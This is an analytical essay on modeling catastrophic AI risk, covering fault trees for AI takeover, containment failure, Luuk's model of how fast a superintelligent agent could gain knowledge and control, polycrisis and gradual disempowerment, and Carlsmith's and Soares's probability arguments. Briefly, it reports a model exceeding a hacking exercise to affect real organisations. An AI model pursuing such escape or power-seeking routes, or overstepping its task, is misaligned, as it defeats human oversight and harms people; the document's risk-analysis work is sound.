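Preventing the disaster requires removing at least one condition from every route. *BFL* (2022), a paper on the logic of fault trees, uses the term "minimal path set" for a smallest set of events whose absence guarantees safety. The three routes here have three conditions each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such sets. One consists of automated force, the failed human check and weak control, so a world that kept human soldiers, reliable human checks and good control of its AI would be safe from all three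 routes.

Real routes overlap more than these do. A misaligned AI might get access to the world through an automated army or through the power grid. Adding an OR gate under "access" to represent these alternatives splits the takeover route into two minimal cut sets, one of which shares automated force with the tyranny route. Keeping human soldiers would then block the tyranny route and one of the two takeover routes.

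None of the three sets would guarantee its outcome. The tyranny route also needs somebody who wants to rule and can extend that rule to the whole world, and the takeover route needs a very capable AI. The nuclear route differs because a crisis and a failed human check could start a nuclear war without any AI. AI belongs in that set only because the top of the tree is restricted to catastrophes to which AI contributes. A tree for preventing every nuclear war would include AI as one of several possible sources of a false alarm. The tree used here leaves out engineered pandemics and every route that nobody has thought of yet.

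Mistakes in a tree's AND and OR gates can matter as much as missing conditions. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a tree in which AI disinformation destabilises an election if AI produces convincing fakes AND human oversight misses them OR AI targets persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms spread the material. Without brackets, this could mean that every route needs the fakes, or that the platform's algorithms could destabilise the election by themselves. A regulator would choose quite different remedies depending on the reading.

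### An early tree for superintelligence

In 2016 *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* applied fault trees to one route in much more detail. Its top gate is an AND. An AI must gain enough power to dominate the world, and it must then act unsafely. Each half needs three conditions:

- **To gain the power**, superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, people must build a "seed AI" that can start the process, and containment must fail.
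- **To act unsafely**, the AI must have unsafe goals because people failed to make them safe and the AI did not correct them itself, and nobody must be able to deter it.

Because Barrett and Baum describe a single route, removing any of the six conditions closes their whole tree.

A seed AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. One of the new designs is a specialist that is worse than people at most things but good at programming and AI research. Such a specialist was speculative in 2016, but today's AI agents already have much of that talent and are far more general.

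The explanation of containment has an error that shows how easy it is to confuse AND and OR gates. In one sentence, containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. The next sentence joins the same two failures with "and". The correct word must be "and", because an AI that became superintelligent but stayed contained would not have gained power over the world.

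Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that people losing control of their future would not in itself be a catastrophe. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe could remove much of the second half of the tree, because an AI able to dominate the world might leave people with no real say even if it treated them well.

In one place Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw, so they wrote "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of measures that developers could build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable as it improves itself. If any one kind were enough to keep the AI safe, all four would have to fail before it became unsafe, which is an AND gate. If the AI needed all four, a single failure would make it unsafe, which is an OR gate. If each kind independently had an even chance of failing, the chance of an unsafe AI would be 1 in 16 with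 the AND gate and 15 in 16 with the OR gate. Exact failure rates would therefore be of little use to someone who did not know how the measures combined.

The conditions can also affect one another. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) put illustrative numbers on parts of the tree and considered the effect of cutting an AI off from the outside world. Isolation should make containment less likely to fail, but it could also keep the AI from learning what people value, which would make unsafe goals more likely. A developer who looked only at the containment branch could therefore miss an increase in total risk.

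This kind of dependence is a general problem for fault trees for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, usually without a good reason. The number of pairs to check for dependence grows quickly, from ten in a model with five parameters to 36 for the nine conditions in the small tree. The experts had not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

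Jackson and colleagues also point out that the classical methods require engineers to list in advance how a system can fail. That is feasible for a nuclear reactor, but not for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. Fault trees are also awkward for harms that feed back into their own causes, and Stamatelatos and colleagues describe how engineers cut such loops to fit them into a tree. A fault tree is much less reliable as a complete account of the danger than as a way to check an argument, where it helps because its author has to state which conditions must occur together.

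### Intelligence, knowledge and control

In November 2026 Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, used a similar chain of conditions to question whether a superintelligent AI could quickly take over the world. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, he argues that people pay too much attention to how intelligent an AI is and too little to what it knows and can do.

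Intelligence here means skill at choosing ideas that turn out to work when somebody tests them, compared with another agent that has the same knowledge and computing power. Knowledge is what the agent can look up without running experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access, so it includes what other authors call access. Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and adds up three sources of impact:

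Impact = IKC + KC + C

IKC is impact through new discoveries, and it needs intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) together. KC is impact through known procedures, which take little intelligence to follow. The final C is impact through control alone. Luuk illustrates the need for knowledge with Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity without the physics of the next two thousand years. Luuk illustrates the power of control with rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and used it to do enormous harm.

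The formula gives control more weight than intelligence. Every term contains C, so doubling control doubles the impact, whereas raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the impact by at most half. Luuk describes the sum as an accounting device rather than a measured law, so it is not evidence that control matters more. It also describes a single moment, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI might use high intelligence to gain knowledge and control later.

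To deal with changes over time, Luuk sets out six conditions, in which "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years:

- **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2:** It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
- **T3:** If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4:** It turns its knowledge into enough control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
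- **T5:** Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
- **T6:** It misuses this ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if:

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a

The formula describes two routes to catastrophe. In the first, the agent already knows enough, perhaps because a dangerous weapon exists and using it requires only an authorisation. In the second, the agent has to learn something first and does so quickly. Luuk thinks quick learning is plausible when the agent can run its tests on a computer, but not when it needs physical experiments. The formula's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Luuk accepts that a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident.

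Both routes include quick conversion of knowledge into control (T4a), which supports Luuk's advice to restrict control. But both also include the existence of a superintelligent agent (T1), so by the same logic, never building one would prevent a fast catastrophe just as well. Ensuring that such an agent did not misuse its abilities would also prevent one.

Luuk gives several arguments against limiting intelligence. If an AI improved itself quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improved slowly, there would also be time for limits on control and knowledge to work. Luuk also argues that a less intelligent system would be less useful, and that another developer might build a smarter one anyway. The argument about speed is weak, because a government could forbid training such a system, just as Luuk wants it to require authorisations in advance. Competition is a problem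 for both policies, since a rival developer could also give its AI wider access. Luuk's best argument is that an AI of ordinary intelligence could still do great harm if it had good instructions and a lot of control.

### How much faster a smarter agent succeeds

Luuk then calculates how much time intelligence saves. An agent has a pool of ideas to test, and a fraction r of them would work. Its intelligence, b, is the probability that it picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its overall chance of picking an idea that works is therefore:

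b + (1 − b)r

Let b1 be the intelligence of the smarter agent and b2 that of the other. If every test takes the same time, the smarter agent reaches its next success M times as fast, on average:

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

If b1 = 0.9, b2 = 0.1 and r = 0.1 (one idea in ten would work), the smarter agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the other with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The smarter agent is therefore about 4.8 times as likely to succeed. It needs 1.1 tests per success on average, and the other needs 5.3.

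The advantage depends on how rare good ideas are:

| Fraction of ideas that work (r) | Advantage of the smarter agent (M) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 9 |

Intelligence makes no difference when every idea works. As good ideas become extremely rare, random picks almost never succeed and the advantage M approaches b1/b2, which is 9 here. Luuk concludes that the advantage can never exceed this ratio, however difficult the task.

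### The simulations

Luuk tested the calculation in a simulated world with 100 possible discoveries, some of which an agent could test only after making others. Most scenarios also included useless ideas that wasted the agent's time. Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each for agents at five levels of intelligence, and measured how long each agent took to make all the useful discoveries it could reach. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. In two scenarios, ten discoveries that many others depended on also required a lengthy authorisation.

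| Scenario | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, no authorisations | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no authorisations | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

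The advantage stayed below 9 in every scenario. Adding useless ideas raised it from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because they slowed the ordinary agent. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and a hard search in the physical world takes a long time. This is a good reason not to treat a large advantage as proof of rapid progress. However, a small advantage is not reassuring if the remaining work is easy, because then even an ordinary agent finishes quickly.

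In the digital case, authorisations cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that they hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, but the ordinary agent lost more time (about 56 units against 41), and the superintelligent agent with authorisations still finished well before the ordinary agent without them. Authorisations provide a delay, which helps only if people use it to notice the danger and respond.

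The simulated authorisations also differ from real ones because they always arrive eventually, and the agent cannot forge them, bypass them or trick anyone into granting them early. A real official could do more good than the simulation allows by refusing, or much less by approving everything.

Physical testing made even a perfect chooser (b = 1) about 95 times slower than in the digital world. This slowdown mostly follows from Luuk's assumption that each physical test lasts 100 times as long. We can use the simulation to work out the consequences of slow experiments, but not to estimate how slow a dangerous experiment would be.

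### What the model takes for granted

The advantage has a ceiling because Luuk defines intelligence as a probability, b, which cannot exceed 1, so the best possible agent can only choose perfectly from a given list. The ceiling of 9 also depends on giving the ordinary agent a score of 0.1, and nobody has measured a human research team's score. With a score of 0.009, the ceiling rises to 100, and the superintelligent agent was about 55 times as fast in the simulated digital and physical worlds without authorisations. The formula therefore shows that the advantage has a limit, but not that the limit is low.

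Luuk acknowledges that real intelligence also includes planning, abstraction and applying the lessons of one test to another, but notes that the perfect chooser was at most 1.12 times as fast as the superintelligent agent, which seems to leave little room for improvement. But both agents had to test ideas from the same list one at a time. A scientist who discovers a general rule may be able to cross out half the list without testing it.

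The model also assumes that a test takes equally long for everyone, which Luuk calls its strongest structural assumption. An AI might speed up every later test by designing better instruments, and Luuk concedes that the simulation cannot show this. Thinking takes no time in the model, so the simulation also leaves out the advantage an AI would have if it could interpret one experiment and plan the next in minutes, when people may need weeks. Luuk argues that parallel experiments let an agent test more ideas but often do not shorten the wait for a decisive result. They also require laboratories and permissions, which others can withhold.

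Luuk argues that reasoning alone cannot replace experiments. Luuk's examples include the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012, and drug development, where clinical trials take years and long-term observation takes decades. These examples show how long it takes to establish a fact or prove that a drug is safe, but an attacker does not need to prove long-term safety and might act on a prediction that is only probably right.

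Luuk acknowledges that the bottleneck largely disappears in purely digital domains, because tests run at the speed of a computer. Rapid financial transfers, or stolen passwords that let an agent reconfigure cloud computers, could do damage before anyone responded. Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people for the most dangerous actions. This would help only if the barrier were separate from the system it guarded. Barriers can also fail by mistake, as in Anthropic's hacking tests, where a configuration error gave the models internet access.

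Luuk accepts that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligent AI could find and exploit in time, restricting control would be futile and only alignment could help. Luuk doubts that every system has such a flaw, because the AI would need to find it, have the means to exploit it and act before anyone responded. How often all three conditions would be met depends on the particular system, and an abstract model cannot determine this.

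Requiring several people to approve dangerous actions could weaken all three routes in the small tree. It could stop one person from commanding an automated army, add a human check to nuclear decisions and limit what a misaligned AI could do. But in the tyranny route, a leader who appoints all the approvers can get any order approved, so the approvers would need to come from institutions the leader does not control, such as a legislature or an independent court.

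## Harms that build up and worsen one another

Many harms grow gradually, but a fault tree treats each condition as either present or absent, with the disaster happening once the last one is in place. A society might cope with any one of higher unemployment, more cyberattacks or less trust in government. All three together might leave it unable to handle its next emergency, and historians might never agree on which event decided the outcome.

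### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. Decisive risk is the more familiar picture, in which one extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under accumulative risk, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These harms spread through particular parts of society and then start to amplify one another, with partial recoveries along the way, whereas a decisive disaster spreads everywhere almost at once. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

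Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

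The trigger in this story, blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms added. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become a global one. COVID-19 is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but it was also a worldwide shock that did not lead to collapse.

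### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument for one into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

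Bales wants to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He also makes three assumptions about the coming decades, which he finished writing down in February 2025. They have held up unevenly:

- **No single actor dominates the world.** This still holds, since no government or company could defy everyone else.
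- **Change is slow enough for people to follow.** This is under strain, because METR's reviews already lag behind Anthropic's new models. But Bales asks only that people be able to engage with events, using AI tools if necessary, and they still can.
- **No AI agent is insatiable, or pursues harmless goals by radically unexpected means.** No known agent resembles the imaginary AI that conquers the world to make paperclips. The part about unexpected means looks shakier, since Claude Mythos 5 sometimes went beyond its hacking exercise and affected real organisations.

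If one of these assumptions failed, the world would not become safer. Other dangers, such as a sudden takeover, would become more pressing.

The claim that AI causes several distinct harms is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and concentrated wealth and power. In early 2025 he called AI's hacking abilities rudimentary, but they no longer are. Lasting mass unemployment is less certain, because AI may also raise productivity and create new work for people.

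Bales gives some examples of harms that interact in pairs. A cyberattack might leak the knowledge needed to make a weapon, and people whom inequality has alienated might believe disinformation more readily. But he relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- **Unrest.** Rising inequality makes more people seek elite positions than can have them. Those who fail may try to overthrow the system, with support from everyone else who feels left out.
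- **Exhaustion.** Emergencies use up money, staff and attention. COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and a series of disasters can make people defeatist.
- **Insulated elites.** Rich people can use a private hospital when an accident shuts the public one, so those with the most power to fix a problem may notice it least.
- **Confusion.** Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong, let alone on what to do.

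The point about elites is weakest for the largest harms, because a gated community offers little protection from a nuclear war.

Harms can also form a loop. For example, disinformation might disrupt the economy and cost people their jobs, and the resulting alienation might make them more susceptible to disinformation. Bales worries most about loops that weaken slowly, or not at all, with each round. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an initial harm of size h causes a further harm of r × h, which causes another of r² × h, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

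h + rh + r²h + … = h / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the loop doubles the initial harm, and with r = 0.9, it multiplies that harm by ten. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something changes. Interacting harms can therefore lead to catastrophe only if the initial harm is very large or r is close to 1 or higher. Nobody has measured r for any of the loops that Bales describes.

Bales suggests three ways a polycrisis could lead to catastrophe, though he admits that this claim is speculative. Weakened institutions might fail to stop a few people from taking power and keeping it. Competition might push the most powerful groups to hand most decisions to AI systems, which pursue the narrow interests of their owners, or easily measured targets such as GDP at the expense of human wellbeing. Or an AI might seize control of a society that was too divided to resist. Such an AI would need less ability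 than one facing a healthy society. If power was already concentrated, it would also have fewer opponents to defeat. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America for this reason.

Harms interact most when governments are weak, but a lasting dictatorship needs a strong government, which creates some tension in the argument. Bales replies that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state first, making way for an authoritarian coup. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the argument that needs support.

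### How AI could worsen other dangers

Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change would be dangerous without AI. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped how AI that already existed, or soon would, could make them worse:

| What AI affects | What might follow | Danger that could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | An arms race or a war between great powers | Nuclear and biological weapons; unsafe advanced AI; neglect of other threats |
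| Relations between states and companies | Lobbying and disputes over regulation | Poor political decisions about any threat |
| Relations between states and citizens | Widespread surveillance | A stable repressive regime |
| Information | Polarisation and false beliefs | Mishandled pandemics and climate change |
| Computer security | More tension between states | The dangers in the first row |

The map also has some direct links, such as the carbon emissions from training large models and the use of AI to design a pathogen.

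Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen illustrate company power with a 2021 dispute over an Australian law that would make technology platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. Governments also have power over companies, as when Anthropic had to withdraw two models.

In the map, tension between states affects five of the six dangers, while surveillance affects only one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve particular attention, though they acknowledge that this comparison is crude because one strong link can matter more than five weak ones. Their conclusion is still sensible, because great-power war is a risk factor for many other dangers. The part about information needs more caution, because later experiments on AI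 persuasion have had mixed results.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could permanently lose power without a disaster or a disobedient AI. They argue that people keep the economy and the state working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

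If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of the influence they now exert without trying. They would no longer have wages to spend, so businesses would have less reason to make what they want. Some of this could begin early, because companies and students might stop investing in human skills as soon as they expected AI to replace those skills, which would make the replacement more likely. In the milder outcome, people would stay rich but no longer decide where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities.

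This can start before replacement is complete. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests that people will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are faster or cheaper, competition could spread their work even when it expresses values that people working alone would not have chosen.

People could try to use one institution to fix problems in another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could shift the problem elsewhere. The payments would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state's goodwill, which Hadshar worries about too. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

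In this scenario, even the owners of AI companies might lose control to systems too fast and complex for them to oversee, whereas the slow concentration of power ends with a few people in charge. The owners' capital may not protect them. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument depends on whether people can still deliberately influence society after it stops needing their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen a society without that need, so history provides no direct test. Citizens might protect their position in advance, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions. But such rules would cost money, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues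 that because the harm comes from how AI enters the economy, much of the work to prevent it would have to happen there, including making sure that people can meet their needs.

### From job losses to a mishandled pandemic

We can test the idea of interacting harms by following one chain and asking how good the evidence is for each link.

1. **AI causes large and lasting job losses (plausible).** AI already automates some office work, but nobody knows whether new kinds of work will make up for it.
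2. **Job losses reduce trust (observed, but mostly for beliefs about job losses).** In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, found that people who thought AI replaced jobs were less satisfied with democracy than people who thought it created them. In experiments in Britain and the United States, describing AI as replacing jobs also lowered people's trust in democracy.
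3. **Distrust weakens institutions (plausible).** *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* notes that the US government can compel few people to get vaccinated outside schools, the military and other government jobs. It has to rely on trust for the rest.
4. **A distrustful society handles a pandemic badly (observed, as a correlation).** *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates where social trust was higher.
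5. **The pandemic becomes a global catastrophe (speculative).** It would have to kill at least 40 times as many people as COVID-19 did.

The evidence for these links has a gap, because the experiments on jobs measured trust in democracy, while trust between people seems to matter more in a pandemic. If the correlations across the 177 countries reflect cause and effect, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. There is some evidence that economic decline also damages trust between people, because the study of US states reports that such decline has weakened families, unions and civic groups among poorer Americans without degrees.

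Distrust might make a pandemic worse even if hospitals and ministries work as well as before. Standard rankings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic did not predict their infection rates, and neither did greater health-care capacity.

These figures also suggest a limit to how much distrust can worsen a pandemic. If more trust would have cut infections by 40%, distrust made the pandemic about 1.7 times as large (1 ÷ 0.6). That is an enormous harm, but far less than the factor of 40 needed for a global catastrophe. Most of the difference would have to come from a deadlier disease or from other failures at the same time.

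### What could slow a spiral

Harms can also weaken one another. A serious accident may lead to stricter rules that prevent other accidents, and companies slowed some of their training after the incidents of 2026. Reactions like these reduce r in the calculation above. If the public response lowers r from 0.9 to 0.5, total harm falls from ten times the initial harm to twice the initial harm.

Bales mentions in footnotes that accidents could encourage regulation and that AI could make governments more capable, but he sets both aside because he is studying a scenario in which things go badly wrong. He also leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as better defences against hackers, and says that a full assessment would have to show that these benefits do not prevent the harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave out most of the benefits. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but we can't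 conclude from either paper whether AI makes society more fragile overall.

Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that worsens harms but none that limits them. People in their scenarios mostly watch as society slides towards disaster, whereas English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, and thinks fear of advanced AI might redirect its development before it arrives.

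The criticism is mostly fair, though Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Resistance also doesn't guarantee safety. The machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect, and Jedlička accepts that a backlash could turn violent or, if it failed, strengthen the existing order. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can protect themselves from the rest.

The public may not react strongly. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Political messages about AI made people less polarised, because pessimists responded more to optimistic messages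 and optimists responded more to pessimistic ones. Optimistic and balanced messages also made people slightly less willing to sign.

This is evidence against a spiral in which AI splits society into hostile camps, but it also casts doubt on Jedlička's expectation of strong resistance. Experiments by Granulo and colleagues also cast doubt on it, because people who read that AI replaces jobs became less willing to take part in decisions about AI. A worried but passive public would do little to slow a spiral. Granulo told LMU, a university in Munich, that people's beliefs might change if they heard that democratic choices can still shape the future of AI.

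### Telling a spiral from separate problems

Layoffs and cyberattacks might increase together only because cheaper AI causes both. To find out whether they interact, researchers could compare towns that suffer similar cyberattacks, some of which had recently lost many jobs. If layoffs make cyberattacks more harmful, the attacks should do more damage in the towns that had lost jobs. If each harm worsens the other, the attacks should also lead to further job losses there.

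Kasirzadeh calls for early-warning signals that society is approaching a dangerous threshold, and slower recovery could be one. Society would be losing its capacity to cope if each blackout of similar size took longer to repair than the last and public trust never quite returned to its earlier level, whereas faster repairs would mean it was learning.

Governments could also learn whether these problems are connected by checking if fixing one helps with the others. For example, they could check whether restoring the incomes of laid-off workers also improves trust and cooperation with health advice.

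Gradual disempowerment is harder to detect because the economy could be growing throughout. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and its role in lobbying and lawmaking. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, and that long-term studies might then reveal a loss of control early. Measuring human influence at one moment would not be enough because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a low score would not show who still had influence or whether the others could get it back.

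A more direct test is whether people can still change course. If voters elect a government that promises to limit AI in the courts, and judges then do the work again, people still have control. If large majorities keep voting for such limits and nothing changes, or if strikes that once stopped an industry no longer slow it down, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that people are losing control.

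## How likely the ingredients are to come together

Suppose a route to catastrophe needs four ingredients, and each has a 50% chance of being present. If they are independent, meaning the presence of some doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance of all four being present is 0.5^4, or about 6%.

Now suppose that the four share a cause, such as a race between states. There is a 50% chance of a race, and each ingredient is 90% likely if there is one and 10% likely if there isn't. Each ingredient still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance that all four come together is 66% (0.9^4) with a race and 0.01% without one, which makes 33% overall. This is about five times as high as it would be if the ingredients were independent, although no single ingredient has become more likely. A shared cause like this is realistic, because rivalry can weaken several safeguards at once.

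There may also be more than one route to a catastrophe. If four independent routes each have a 5% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. A shared cause lowers this figure, but usually not by much. If a race were as likely as not, and each route were 9% likely with a race and 1% likely without one, the total would still be about 18%. It would fall to 5% only if the four routes always happened together.

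### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of arithmetic to AI systems that seek power their developers never meant them to have. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help them. He gives six premises, each with the probability that it comes true by 2070 if the earlier ones do:

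1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
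6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the figures gives about 5%. Each figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the premises do not need to be independent. But Carlsmith does have to imagine accurately how the world would look if the earlier premises were true, which is hard.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the first two premises now look too low. AI agents carry out multi-step plans, AI has been more persuasive than elite debaters, and companies compete to sell the most capable systems. If both premises are treated as certain, multiplying the other four probabilities gives about 10%. Carlsmith had already raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

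The adjusted 10% is still too simple, because the speed of progress also affects the other premises. When Carlsmith gave the third premise 40%, he noted that fifty years is a long time to learn how to control the objectives of such systems. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, developers will have had far less time. His fourth and fifth premises, however, require people to respond badly to earlier warnings, and some companies did slow part of their training after the incidents of 2026. No AI system has yet come anywhere near causing $1 trillion of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

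Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he gave the full range as 0.1% to 40%.

One commenter in that discussion thought 95% confidence in avoiding such a catastrophe was far too high, and suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any step almost certain, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion seems. Someone who never went above 80% would give a ten-step argument a probability of at most 0.8^10, or about 11%, even if every step were certain. Carlsmith reworked his argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so this is a weak check. He also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. Another commenter defended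 the method, arguing that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that looking at each step corrects for this.

A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two to account for such cases. The figure also excludes AI-assisted terrorism, coups and every other route in which AI does not seek power for itself.

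### The same arithmetic in reverse

While Carlsmith considers how many things would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares considers how many would have to go right to avoid one, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), published under his online name, So8res. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and "disjunctive" means that many separate failures could each lead to ruin. Soares has put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

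He lists many things that must go right. A leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI to keep the world from being destroyed, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and their team must not split up or leak its methods.

If survival took ten such successes, each independent and 80% likely, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving. The same calculation made a ten-step catastrophe look unlikely. The choice of which outcome to break into steps can therefore determine the estimate before anyone looks at the evidence.

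So8res accepts that the successes are correlated, since people who can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and adding to the list cannot push it below the chance that humanity is more competent than he thinks. He has little hope of that, citing the US government's handling of COVID-19. He also accepts that a very good technical solution might make some of the other successes unnecessary.

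A commenter called titotal objected that the argument assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. In the board game Go, professionals last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. But a computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, whereas taking over the world would require actions in the physical world, where tests take time and opponents can change the rules. The objection is serious because if people can contain an early failure and learn from it, they don't need to get everything right the first time.

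### When one protection is enough

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also ask what could save humanity, but in their model any one of four protections is enough. AI destroys humanity only if scientific barriers, a ban, harmless goals, and detection and shutdown all fail. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier protections having failed.

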